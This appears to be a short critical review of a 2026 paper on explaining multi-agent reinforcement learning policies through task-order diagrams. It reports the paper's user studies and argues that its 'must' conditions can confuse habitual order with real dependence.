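*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) presents a method for explaining the behavior of teams of trained agents without changing anything they do. The agents act separately and see only nearby parts of a grid, in tasks such as search and rescue or moving goods in a warehouse. For each recorded episode, the method draws a diagram of which agents completed which tasks, with arrows for the order of tasks when the agents' records show it. When two agents work separately, their records may not show whose task came first, so the diagram leaves those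 tasks unordered.

The method then answers three kinds of question. To explain when agents 2 and 4 do task C, it finds the shortest set of conditions that separates the moments when they did C from the other moments. A typical answer is that task A must be complete and task B may need to be, where "may" means that the order of B and C is unclear. To explain why agents don't do a task in a given situation, it lists the conditions that are present in successful cases but missing in this one. To explain what the agents do next, it lists the tasks that followed, separating definite from possible ones.

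In a study with 20 people, those using the diagrams' summaries answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly on average, compared with 3.1 for those using summaries that showed each agent separately. In a second study, with 21 people, the answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions helped people predict the agents' behaviour better than a simpler method's answers did. The simpler method left out uncertain conditions and the order of tasks between agents, so part of the gain may have come from giving people more information. Still, both studies measured what people could do with an explanation of trained policies, whereas CEMA's study collected ratings and AXIS used a language model as the judge.

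The method's weak point is its use of "must", which it infers from the order of events in recorded episodes. Suppose robots in a search and rescue task always put out a fire before reaching a victim because the fire is closer to where they start. The method would report that the fire must be out before the rescue, even though the robots might rescue the victim just as readily with the fire still burning. "May" only expresses doubt about the order of events, and knowing the order wouldn't show that one task depends on the other. In the largest warehouse test, with 4 agents and 19 tasks, every condition in the answers was a "may", so readers learned of no definite requirement.

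An investigator with the simulator could check each "must" by starting an episode just before the rescue, with the fire still burning, and seeing whether the robots go ahead with it. If they do, "the robots usually put out the fire first" would be an accurate replacement.
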